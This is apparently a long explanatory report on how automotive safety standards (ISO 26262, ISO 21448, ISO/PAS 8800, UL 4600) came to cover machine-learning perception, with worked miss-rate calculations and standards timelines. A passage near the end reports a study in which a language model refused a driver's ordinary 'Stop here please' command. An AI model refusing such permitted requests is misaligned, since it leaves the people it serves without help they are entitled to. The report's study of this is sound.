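| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in even daylight, whom the detector reliably finds | Area 2: a pedestrian in front of a low sun, whom it has missed in tests |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd scene that nobody has tested but the detector would handle | Area 3: a pedestrian in sunlight reflected off a glass building, whom it would miss, though nobody has thought of this |

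Developers have to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Once they know about the low sun, they can add a radar, restrict the function when the sun dazzles the camera, or hand control back to the driver, and then test the result in low sun. To shrink Area 3, they drive and simulate widely, look for surprises and move whatever they find into Area 2. They also estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a criterion set beforehand, perhaps derived from accident statistics. They keep monitoring the cars after sale.

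The estimate can require a great deal of driving. Suppose the criterion allows one dangerous miss per million kilometres. If misses occurred at random at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in *n* million kilometres would be e⁻ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3. A test fleet would therefore have to drive about three million kilometres without a dangerous miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the car meets the criterion. Salay and his co-authors noted in 2017 that training can produce a different network even from the same data. Strictly speaking, developers would have to restart the count after each retraining unless they could show that the earlier results still hold.

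Researchers soon applied the four areas to machine learning. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs unlike the training data as an example of unknown hazards, and inputs from outside the operational design domain as an example of known ones. Both examples help someone building an alarm for unfamiliar images, but neither marks the boundary of an area, because the boundaries depend on what the developers know. A network can unexpectedly miss a person in a scene much like its training images, and low sun is a known hazard within the operational design domain of nearly every car.

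### Training in the 2019 and 2022 texts

ISO standards distinguish normative text, which a company must follow to claim conformity, from informative text, which only offers help. In both versions of ISO 21448, the introduction mentions machine learning and an annex covers training. The entries on the 2022 standard's annex come from the 2021 draft, which ISO put to a vote of the national bodies.

| | 2019 PAS | 2022 standard |
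|---|---|---|
| Levels of automation | Chiefly 1 and 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Passage on training | Annex G, "Implications for off-line training" | Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning" |
| Length | About two pages | About six pages |
| Status | Informative | Informative |

Off-line training is training that ends before the software goes into use. The passage roughly tripled in length and got a new title that covers more than training, but it remained advice. The PAS has about eight pages on a worked example of false alarms in automatic emergency braking, four times as many as on training. ISO wrote the PAS mainly for driver assistance, where false braking was the more pressing worry, as the ASIL example suggests.

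The normative clauses do cover a trained detector indirectly, by requiring a company to identify the detector's insufficiencies, set a criterion for acceptable risk and gather evidence that the car meets it. Salay and Czarnecki observed in 2018, when the PAS was still a draft, that it dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests but had no counterpart to the software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The later annexes did not change that. A company could conform to the 2022 standard without following any of the advice on training data, and ISO did not publish requirements for such data until ISO/PAS 8800.

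### Whether the older standards covered learned software in principle

A defender of these standards could reply that they never needed to name machine learning. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 works the same way however the software was written. A network fails as other programs do, by giving a wrong output for some input, and the Waterloo group itself concluded that the existing rules for analysing failures still apply. Companies may replace unsuitable methods if they justify the replacement. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, 2019) showed how to fit the development of a trained system into the standard's existing phases and documents. Since 2019, ISO 21448 has explicitly included functions that use machine learning.

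From 2019 at the latest, a standard dealt with the kind of risk that arises when a car misses a pedestrian in glare. But Radlak, who had good reason to stress how well ISO 26262 and machine learning fit together, wrote that the standard's requirements do not cover the specific properties of machine learning, such as requirements for data sets, measures of performance and the difficulty of interpreting a network. His scheme gives a company a place to file its description of the training images, but does not establish how many images of wheelchair users are enough or who should check the labels.

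The freedom to substitute methods has the same limit. A company that replaces code inspection with a review of its training data must explain why the review is as good, and the assessor must judge that explanation without an agreed benchmark. Two suppliers could train their detectors on very different data, document the work equally well and both claim conformity. An assessor could reject the weaker detector under ISO 21448 if it missed too many people in tests, but if it passed, the assessor would have no requirement to cite against its training data.

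## What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of a learned component

Since ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024, assessors who doubt a supplier's training data have had requirements to cite. The document is 172 pages long, with about 16 on data alone, whereas the annex to ISO 21448 has about six pages on machine learning as a whole. A company that claims conformity must meet the requirements, but it can choose most of the numbers and methods itself. ISO limits the document to AI installed in series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. It doesn't cover how to develop AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside camera that warns of pedestrians, but it does cover the risk such a system can create for the vehicle.

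### How it builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions, such as when a memory fault corrupts a detector's weights. It builds on ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies, such as when a detector with intact weights overlooks a wheelchair user. For these insufficiencies, the document adds a causal model that links output errors to their root causes, from which developers derive safety requirements. Developers still carry out the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle under the older standards, then pass the resulting requirements to the team responsible for the AI.

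ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO 21448 does not apply to this controller because it doesn't need to perceive the traffic around the car.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar case, a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in a car battery. The trained network comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while hand-written code that prepares its inputs comes under ISO 26262. The paper proposes a simple hand-written monitor that can block the network's output when voltage and temperature suggest that the battery may overheat. Engineers can check the monitor by conventional means, but the network must still meet safety requirements unless the monitor catches every dangerous failure.

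The researchers fixed single bits of the network's inputs at 0 or 1 to see how it reacts to faulty sensors. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most, yet temperature faults changed the network's estimates least. Nobody could have predicted that from the input data alone, which is a good argument for this kind of testing. They left testing the monitor itself for later.

Two informative annexes address problems that researchers raised in 2017 and 2018. Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, like the one the Waterloo group had done. Annex F explains how to identify software units inside a neural network, which had puzzled participants in the Swedish workshops.

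ISO/PAS 8800 adapts general ideas such as redundancy and virtual testing from ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), the cross-industry report on AI in safety functions. That report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a Technical Specification, so it can contain requirements.

### What the developer has to produce

ISO/PAS 8800 organizes the work into an AI safety lifecycle that starts with the assurance argument and safety requirements, moves through data, training and testing, and continues after the car is sold. The team may have to return to an earlier stage if test results are poor or problems appear on the road.

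*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises what the requirements, design, data and testing stages involve. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker Qualcomm, adds safety analysis and monitoring.

| Stage | What the developer must produce |
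|---|---|
| Assurance argument | A safety case for the AI system, with evidence for its claims |
| Safety requirements | A definition of the inputs the system must handle, requirements for its performance on them, and a list of known weaknesses |
| Architecture | A design, a development process and the trained component, with reasons for the choice of technology |
| Data | A dataset lifecycle, requirements for the dataset and a safety analysis of it |
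| Verification and validation | Reports on tests of the AI system, alone and as part of the vehicle system |
| Safety analysis | An account of possible errors, their causes and the countermeasures |
| Monitoring in use | A process for finding new risks, responding to them and approving modified software again |

Hawkins, who works at the University of York and belongs to the British committee that follows SC 32, illustrates these stages with a stop-sign detector. He starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which he does not specify. After considering the frame rate, speed and braking distance, he requires the detector to find stop signs in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

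Engineers then have to turn these requirements into something they can measure during training. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The detector must reach that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. Because a good result on false alarms could hide a poor one on missed signs, the developer has to show that 0.90 is enough to satisfy each original requirement.

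For the architecture, Hawkins retrains a network from an automated lorry, which saves time because both vehicles use similar roads. He trains many versions and chooses the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes none of these choices, but it requires the developer to justify them.

ISO/PAS 8800 goes furthest beyond the older standards in its requirements for data. Developers must look for gaps in the dataset that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and link every dataset requirement to a safety requirement. In Hawkins's example, the team has about 52,000 images of 43 types of German road sign, but the car will drive in Britain. The team removes signs that Britain doesn't use, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed limit signs. It has too few images of heavy rain, so it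 adds artificial ones. A company could skip all this and still conform to ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a minimum number of images of wheelchair users either, but a developer who never checked whether there were enough would have no dataset analysis to show an assessor.

Every test of the AI component needs a pass/fail criterion, and the tests must also give confidence that the system has no unintended functions. In Hawkins's example, people who had no part in developing the model assemble the final test images. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent driver, but a value on an image-processing scale does not show whether it is.

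If a test fails, the safety analysis has to find the cause, which may lie in the requirements, the data or the design of the network. Each needs a different remedy. After the vehicle is sold, the developer keeps collecting data from the road and periodically reviews the assurance argument. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes monitoring software that checks an AI component against formal rules while it runs and keeps a log for auditors. The paper argues that this software supports the clauses on operational monitoring.

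### A pedestrian detector in numbers

The makers of a hypothetical self-driving city car might decide that it may fail to detect a pedestrian in its path at most once per million kilometres. If it meets such a pedestrian every 100 kilometres, it has 10,000 encounters per million kilometres, so the detector may miss at most one in 10,000.

Detection is harder in some conditions than in others, so the team divides the one permitted miss among them:

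| Condition | Encounters per million km | Permitted misses | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 7,000 | 0.35 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Night, street lighting | 2,500 | 0.40 | 1 in 6,250 |
| Low sun or heavy rain | 500 | 0.25 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1 in 10,000 |

A car that stays within all three limits meets its overall goal, but a pedestrian in low sun could still be ten times as likely to go undetected as one in ordinary daylight. The team must justify or reduce that difference, for example by adding a radar or making the car slow down.

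These rates apply to whole encounters, but engineers often measure detectors frame by frame. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and the car needs only one detection in ten frames to stop in time, independent misses pose almost no risk, because the chance of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰.

Now suppose the detector never recognises one pedestrian in 200, perhaps because of an unusual coat, and misses everyone else in a random 0.5% of frames. Its miss rate per frame is

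0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.005 ≈ 0.01

The average miss rate per frame is still 1%, but the car now fails to detect one out of every 200 pedestrians in all ten frames. It would miss 50 pedestrians per million kilometres instead of one. Because the average is the same in both cases, the team has to set and test its requirement for whole encounters.

If developers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that always finds 19 signs out of 20 and never finds the twentieth would meet the 95% target in Hawkins's stop-sign requirement. The car would then drive past that sign unless something else, such as a map, made it stop.

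The team also has to show that the detector meets the limits, using the same reasoning as for the test fleet under ISO 21448. If the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, the detector would have about a 5% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of missing nobody in 30,000 independent encounters. After 30,000 encounters without a miss, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. With one miss, the team would need about 47,000 encounters to make the same claim.

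Each limit needs its own test. If the component misses no pedestrians, the team needs about 60,000 encounters to show that it meets the daylight limit, 19,000 for the night limit and 6,000 for the limit in low sun or heavy rain. At 500 encounters per million kilometres, collecting those 6,000 in ordinary driving would take 12 million kilometres, so the team would have to stage or simulate many of them. It also has to make sure that the encounters are independent. If 30,000 frames show the same 100 pedestrians, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent samples, which even with no misses could only show that the miss rate is below about 3%.

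ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the first step in this example, which turns a goal for the whole car into a miss rate for the detector. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the document for assuming that developers have already taken this step under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and argues that they have not for level 3 systems. The step was easy here because the car had only one way to detect a pedestrian. It is harder in a real car, where cameras, radars and maps share the task and low sun or heavy rain may affect several of them at once.

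### What the standard leaves open

ISO explains in the introduction that it gives principles instead of detailed requirements because AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for one set of detailed rules to ensure an acceptable risk. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the document as strictly non-prescriptive about implementation. Even specialists can evidently read the document differently, since the same paper treats artificial edge cases as mandatory, whereas the testing requirements that Hawkins lists leave the source of the test cases open.

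ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning but covers only the principles of well-established kinds. It does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks, so an engineer who wants to know how to test a particular type of deep network will need other guidance.

The document also gives no specific guidelines for development tools that use AI, although such tools are already in use. Clause 15 covers only confidence in development tools generally. In Hawkins's example, the team uses generative AI to add glare and rain to images and checks a random sample of the results. If the artificial rain looks unlike real rain, the detector may learn to handle the artificial rain instead, and a test set made with the same tool may not reveal the problem.

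Developers still have to use a lot of judgement, as an example from Abbaspour and colleagues shows. A car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but its perception software mistakenly places it on the motorway and offers the driver hands-off driving. They rate severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, and the total of 6 is too low for an ASIL. They argue that the component still needs an analysis under ISO 21448 and, because it uses AI, ISO/PAS 8800, since the driver could be hurt without any malfunction. Some developers take such a rating to mean that a component needs no further safety work, but the paper's argument is sound because an ASIL measures only the risk from malfunctions.

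The paper's illustrative requirements are less convincing. The software must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a suitable road, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and produce at least five confidence scores a second. If each score counts as a classification, five a second comes to 180,000 in ten hours. The 99% target would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other target allows one. The paper offers the figures only as a proof of concept, but a real developer could set similarly mismatched targets, and ISO/PAS 8800 has no standard figures that would reveal the mistake.

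### End-to-end driving and language models

ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular vehicle functions, so it covers learned driving policies as well as detectors. But its guidance on deriving requirements concentrates on supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each example. That suits a pedestrian detector. An end-to-end system can learn similarly from recordings of human drivers, but these show only what the drivers did, which may not have been safe. Such a system may also have no separate pedestrian detector for which a team could set a miss rate.

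*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports the view that developers can hardly justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because there are few validated standards for such technology. The paper instead builds on a form of safety case that also records possible objections to the argument. *UniSTPA* (2025) proposes a framework for analyzing the safety of end-to-end driving. Both papers propose methods, but neither gives regulators a threshold to enforce.

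Vision-language-action models add another difficulty, because they combine camera images with written or spoken instructions to produce driving actions. A passenger could tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two templates for safety cases, one arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both are needed, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The paper applies the templates to SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator, in nine situations such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection. This shows that the templates can organise an argument, but a safety case based on simulated traffic is weak evidence that a system is safe on real streets.

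*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, makes the most direct criticism of ISO/PAS 8800. It examines large language models that turn spoken commands into vehicle controls. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such a model's aims under "value alignment", meaning behaviour that fits human values and the intent behind the system. The standard suggests measures such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework and a specification of values, but has only a few short sections on the subject. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex section "Alignment of intention" took up a page at most. Feakins and colleagues consider the standard's guidance incomplete for a model that controls a car.

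They tested four language models with Talk2Drive, an open-source research program, by speaking 30 commands to each. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action. A car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. A faster language model would remove only part of the delay, since transcribing the speech alone took more than a second on average.

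When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the other three models chose to stop. The models' choices matched those of a simple keyword program in 57 to 70% of cases, but this agreement is weak evidence about safety. For example, given "Please speed up", the keyword program and all four models chose a lane change to the left. The test used only 30 commands and one research program, so it shows that such failures can happen, not how often they do. A single refusal to stop is still enough to show that a safety case must address refusals.

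A carmaker that buys its language model from an AI laboratory has little control over the model's training and may not know what data went into it. The carmaker can test the finished model and add a monitor, but it cannot produce the dataset requirements and analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for unless the laboratory supplies the information.

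## How long the standards took, measured from project records

When ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, deep networks had been in series cars for just over nine years. Either the committee wrote slowly or it started late, and the remedies differ. Four measures keep the two apart:

- Coverage lag is the time from the first series deployment of a technique to the first published standard that gives requirements for it.
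- Start lag is the time from that deployment to the registration of a standards project on the technique.
- Drafting time is the time from a project's registration to publication.
- Revision interval is the time between two editions of the same standard.

If the registered project produces the first standard, the coverage lag is the start lag plus the drafting time. The revision interval matters when a committee decides to cover a new technique in the next edition of an existing standard, because the technique may wait for most of an interval.

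### From October 2015 to December 2024

Mobileye's deep networks reached customers' cars in October 2015. ISO registered the project for ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 September 2021, a start lag of 71 months. It published the document on 13 December 2024, after 39 months of drafting. The coverage lag is therefore 110 months, or nine years and two months, and about 65% of it passed before ISO registered the project.

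Even if the committee had written the document in a day, the lag would have been almost six years. If ISO had registered the project in October 2015 and drafted at its actual pace, the document would have appeared in January 2019.

Thirty-nine months was still a long time for a PAS, a type of document meant for urgent needs. The committee spent most of that time agreeing on what to write. Writing and commenting had taken 30 months by the time ISO approved the committee draft on 27 March 2024. The final draft followed in August and publication in December. The compulsory eight-week ballot would account for about 5% of the total.

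Setting up working groups also took some of the time. JSAE's *Road Vehicle Standardization 2021* (2021) lists the subcommittee's projects as of September 2021, including ones on spark plugs, circuit breakers and cables. It gives a working group for every project except the one on AI, where the working-group entry reads "Under development".

### How the other projects compare

The first edition of ISO 26262 took the longest, at six years. In *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles*, Ross (2016) recalls that the first ISO meeting on it took place in Berlin from 31 October to 2 November 2005. (The book prints the year as 2015, but the surrounding events show that he means 2005.) ISO published the edition in November 2011.

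Work on the second edition began in January, evidently of 2015, according to *Safety first and second*, Rogerson's report from an industry conference. ISO published that edition in December 2018 and started work on the third edition's software volume on 21 October 2024.

The start of work on ISO 21448 is harder to date. The work began during the revision of ISO 26262, so the PAS of January 2019 probably took less than four years. In the table, "so far" means up to October 2026.

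| Document | Project start | Publication | Drafting time | Revision interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, first edition | Late 2005 (first meeting) | November 2011 | 6 years | None |
| ISO 26262, second edition | January 2015 | December 2018 | 3 years 11 months | 7 years 1 month |
| ISO 26262, third edition | 21 October 2024 | Not yet | 2 years so far | 7 years 10 months so far |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | 2015 or later | January 2019 | Probably under 4 years | None |
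| ISO 21448 | Uncertain | 30 June 2022 | Uncertain | 3 years 5 months after the PAS |
| ISO 21448, revision | 14 October 2025 | Not yet | 1 year so far | 4 years 3 months so far |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 11 December 2020 | 2025 | 4 to 5 years | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 10 September 2021 | 13 December 2024 | 3 years 3 months | None |

The AI project was fairly quick by comparison. It took eight months less than the second edition of ISO 26262, which revised an existing text, and at least nine months less than ISO/TS 5083, the specification on automated driving. Starting earlier could have saved several years, compared with perhaps one year from a faster committee.

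The long gaps between editions of ISO 26262 also explain why a separate document made sense. Deep networks reached customers nine months after work on the second edition began. If ISO had waited until the third edition to cover them, the coverage lag would have been at least 12 years.

### Counting from other events and other standards

The nine-year figure depends on which deployment starts the count and which standard ends it. The next table varies both. A negative lag means the standard came before the deployment.

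| First deployment | Start lag for ISO/PAS 8800 | Coverage lag to ISO/PAS 8800 | Share before the project began | Coverage lag to UL 4600 (April 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pedestrian detector, May 2010 | 11 years 4 months | 14 years 7 months | 78% | 9 years 11 months |
| Deep networks, October 2015 | 5 years 11 months | 9 years 2 months | 65% | 4 years 6 months |
| Public driverless service, October 2020 | 11 months | 4 years 2 months | 22% | −6 months |
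| End-to-end driving policy, 2024 | Negative, since the project was already running | Under 1 year | None | About −4 years |

Weaker evidence suggests that production cars had trained vehicle detectors in 2007. Counting from then would lengthen the lag to ISO/PAS 8800 to more than 17 years. At the other extreme, UL 4600 came out about four years before Tesla's end-to-end software.

Some of these combinations make more sense than others. UL 4600 fits Waymo's service well because it covers the safety case for a self-driving vehicle, but someone who bought a car with a warning camera in 2015 could expect little from it. Waymo's service is also not a series deployment in the sense of a car that ordinary customers can buy. Most people first encountered learned perception through driver assistance, and for that the relevant lag is to ISO/PAS 8800. It is nine years or more, whether measured from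 2010 or 2015.

The definition of coverage lag counts only requirements, so it excludes ISO's PAS of January 2019, whose annex discusses training but only gives advice. Counting the PAS would shorten the lag, measured from October 2015, to three years and three months. That figure is more informative for readers who think good advice is nearly as useful to engineers as a requirement, but not for those who have to settle a contract dispute or assess a supplier.

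Whether most of the delay came before the project also depends on the starting event. It did for learned perception in driver assistance. For the driverless service, ISO registered its project within a year, and drafting took up nearly four fifths of the delay. By then the committee could draw on a good deal of earlier work, so the quick start doesn't prove that it had become more alert to new products.

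### The revisions under way

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. A PAS expires after six years, so it would have needed a successor anyway. The committee first considered another PAS, in two parts, but then turned to a full International Standard. The proposal for that standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, arrived on 3 March. On 16 March, the committee abandoned the second part of the proposed PAS, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*.

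ISO registered Parts 1 and 2 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* on 7 October 2026. Part 1 will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will contain the AI safety lifecycle and general requirements that apply to any AI technology or use. Later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning.

This division lets ISO revise the chapters that become outdated fastest without reopening the rest. It also means that the two parts now in progress will not fully replace the PAS, which concentrates on machine learning. If Parts 1 and 2 take 39 months, as the PAS did, they will appear in January 2030, 11 months before the PAS reaches its six-year limit. At the pace of ISO 26262's second edition, they would appear in September 2030, three months before the limit. A part on machine learning that started a year after Parts 1 and 2 would appear after the limit at either pace.

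Work on two Technical Reports began on 2 June 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. The first, listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, should show engineers how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to actual functions. The second, listed in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, deals with measurement, where ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to choose most of their own numbers. As Technical Reports, neither can contain requirements.

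The revision of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO began it on 14 October 2025 and opened the study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft's scope still covers driving automation levels 1 to 5.

### When the third edition of ISO 26262 may appear

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes, and Part 10 (ISO, 2026), which contains the guidelines, both went to 12-week enquiry ballots on 14 October 2026. The ballots will close on 6 January 2027.

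In January 2024, Ward, who heads functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, wrote in *Developments in ISO 26262* (2024) that the new version would likely be published in the last quarter of 2027, "subject to change". UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the same month, forecast publication no earlier than 2027. The rules allow a 2027 date, but only if the committee resolves all comments, holds any final ballot and publishes within 12 months of the enquiry's close.

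ISO has recently needed longer than that. It closed the enquiry for ISO 21448 on 14 April 2021 and published the standard on 30 June 2022, fourteen and a half months later. The same interval would put the third edition of ISO 26262 in late March 2028. The second edition took longer still, about 27 months from its enquiry drafts of September 2016 to publication, and that pace would put the third edition in January 2029.

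Earlier forecasts also tended to give dates that were too soon. Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design* gave January 2018 for the second edition of ISO 26262. While ISO 21448 was in draft, Chaussis reported a target of the first quarter of 2022. JSAE thought ISO/TS 5083 could appear in 2022 if the work went smoothly.

| Document | Forecast | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition | January 2018 | December 2018 | 11 months |
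| ISO 21448 | First quarter of 2022 | June 2022 | 3 months |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2022 | 2025 | At least 2 years |

ISO/PAS 8800, by contrast, came out six months before the due date in its catalogue record, 10 June 2025, though a committee can extend such dates. Three forecasts that proved too early and one due date that proved too late are too few to correct new forecasts reliably, but together with the ballot dates they make 2028 a better guess than 2027.

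Whenever the third edition appears, it will not close the gap in learned perception. UL expected it to include updates for artificial intelligence, but the ballot text of Part 8 still excludes nominal performance. ISO 21448 and the ISO 8800 series therefore still cover how well a fault-free detector recognises pedestrians.

### What the dates leave out

Registration is a convenient starting point because ISO records it to the day, but work usually begins earlier. Ross dates the first structures of ISO 26262 to 2004, when a German group of carmakers and suppliers drew them up and began contacting committees abroad. The project was still called the "FAKRA-Norm", after that German committee, when the ISO group first met. For the third edition, UL says preparation began in autumn 2023, and ISO received the proposal for one of the volumes on 8 July 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety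 — Part 10* was registered on 21 October 2024, so measuring from registration leaves out about a year of work.

Work relevant to ISO/PAS 8800 also began before the project itself. In the proposal, ISO planned to harmonise ideas from the annexes of ISO 21448 and from ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 report on automated driving, and to build on the cross-industry report on AI and functional safety, which was still in preparation. The enquiry draft of ISO 21448, which had about six pages on machine learning, had been out for nearly eight months when ISO registered the AI project. The start lag of 71 months is therefore the time without a project on the subject, though some committee members were writing about it during that period.

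Engineers and regulators can also use a standard before its publication. Chaussis described the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 as ready for operational use. On 5 July 2021, almost a year before the final text was published, ISO gave the draft to the United Nations working party that drafts rules for automated vehicles (ISO, 2021). That September, ISO told the same working party about ISO/PAS 8800, within weeks of the project's registration (ISO, 2021). A company that took part in the drafting could have changed its training process long before ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024.

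Other companies may take much longer. Mobileye usually needed five to seven years to get a product into production cars. If that is still typical, some detectors whose developers followed ISO/PAS 8800 from the first day will reach customers around 2030. Coverage lag measures when requirements became available, but pedestrians benefit only once cars designed to meet those requirements are on the road.

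The dates also don't measure quality. ISO published its first text on SOTIF early, three years and five months before the full standard, but that text had only two pages of advice on training. A committee could reduce its coverage lag to a few months by publishing a single vague requirement.

### Whether the technique was too immature

One defence of the delay is that a safety standard should record methods that work, and that nobody had such methods for neural networks in 2015. A standard written then could have required companies to run useless tests. Borg and his colleagues thought some delay was inevitable for much the same reason.

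At the actual drafting pace, the counterfactual project started in October 2015 would have finished in January 2019, the month ISO published its first SOTIF document. That document's annex has two pages on training, which roughly indicate what the experts could have agreed on by then. A dedicated group would have given the subject more than an annex, but the two pages suggest that a 2019 standard would have been much thinner than ISO/PAS 8800.

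The defence depends on the committee having considered trained software and decided to wait, but there is little sign of this in 2015. Rogerson's report lists what the experts wanted from the second edition of ISO 26262: coverage of lorries, buses and motorcycles, guidance on semiconductors, cybersecurity, and clearer definitions of several terms. The semiconductor group had more than 100 participants. The committee was still open to adding groups before the end of the year, and deep networks reached customers that October, but the report does not mention machine learning. Rogerson, as a journalist, may have left it out, but Ross, who had followed the standard from the beginning, did not mention it either. His 2016 preface lists topics for future revisions, including security and systems that keep working after a failure.

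The technology's immaturity is an even weaker explanation for the delay in setting standards for the older detectors. By 2010 engineers had used trained classifiers for years. Mobileye's team had sorted its training images by pose and lighting in 2004, so checking a dataset for missing poses or lighting conditions would not have required unusual work. Such a requirement doesn't depend on knowing the best network or the right error rate.

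ISO/PAS 8800 shows that a committee can publish before a technique settles. ISO published it nine years after deep neural networks had reached the road, without covering them in detail, and started planning its replacement soon afterwards. Throughout this period, ISO also had provisional document types for unsettled subjects. A poor PAS would have lapsed, so the risk of publishing too early was smaller than the defence implies.

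Waiting caused problems for approval authorities as well as for companies that had to invent their own requirements. According to WP.29's *AI*, a proposal to the UN forum that sets vehicle regulations, manufacturers present approval authorities with vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and the authorities lack "a frame of reference" for auditing how developers built them.

The argument from immaturity is most convincing for the first part of the start lag. In April 2018 SAE published the Waterloo group's analysis, which named training data as a gap in ISO 26262 and proposed requirements for it. By then, 30 of the 71 months had passed. During the other 41, the committee knew, or could easily have known, what a first set of requirements might address. It spent some of that time expanding the advice on machine learning in ISO 21448, so a project registered in 2018 would have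 competed with that work for experts. But even with an extra year of drafting, the project would have finished in mid-2022, about two and a half years before ISO/PAS 8800.

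## UL 4600 and its three editions

Underwriters Laboratories, the American non-profit whose standards arm is now UL Standards & Engagement, published UL 4600 about 13 months after the first draft and replaced it with a new edition twice in the following three years. This was much faster than ISO, which took 39 months to write ISO/PAS 8800 and just over seven years to revise ISO 26262. UL 4600 then had no new editions after March 2023, at least for a while.

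### A draft, a panel and a vote

On 26 April 2018 Mike Wagner, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle safety firm Edge Case Research, gave a talk on self-driving cars at an Underwriters Laboratories event. Afterwards Deborah Prince, a standards programme manager at the organisation, began talking to him about writing a standard, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Wagner's colleague Philip Koopman, who also taught at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor.

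The draft appeared in March 2019, according to the timeline in UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). It came from a small team. In *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues (2019) thanked only people from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research for helping to draft it.

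A larger group then had to approve the text. Underwriters Laboratories follows the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards publishers in the United States. For UL 4600 it assembled a voting panel of 31 people, which included members from developers such as Argo AI, Aurora and Uber, as well as Intel, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the Center for Auto Safety, the US Department of Transportation and several universities. The panel had to represent different interests, and its size was limited. Anyone else could register as a stakeholder and have a say in revisions, but could not vote.

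Underwriters Laboratories released a review draft in October 2019 and a voting draft in December. The panel worked through hundreds of comments, and the 281-page standard came out on 1 April 2020.

### How the safety case works

"We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman told Mobility Engineering about UL 4600, which contains no driving test for a vehicle to pass. Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", points that a developer might otherwise overlook. Two examples are a strip of black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt and lightning striking a moving vehicle. The prompts come in four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended.

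Developers can set aside prompts that don't matter for their vehicle, but they have to justify doing so. UL (2023) gives the example of a developer who excludes snow from the operational design domain. Forecasts can be wrong, so the developer must still explain in the safety case what the vehicle does if it starts snowing during a journey. If the vehicle stops in its lane, the developer needs evidence that unexpected snow is rare enough in that area to make the added risk acceptable.

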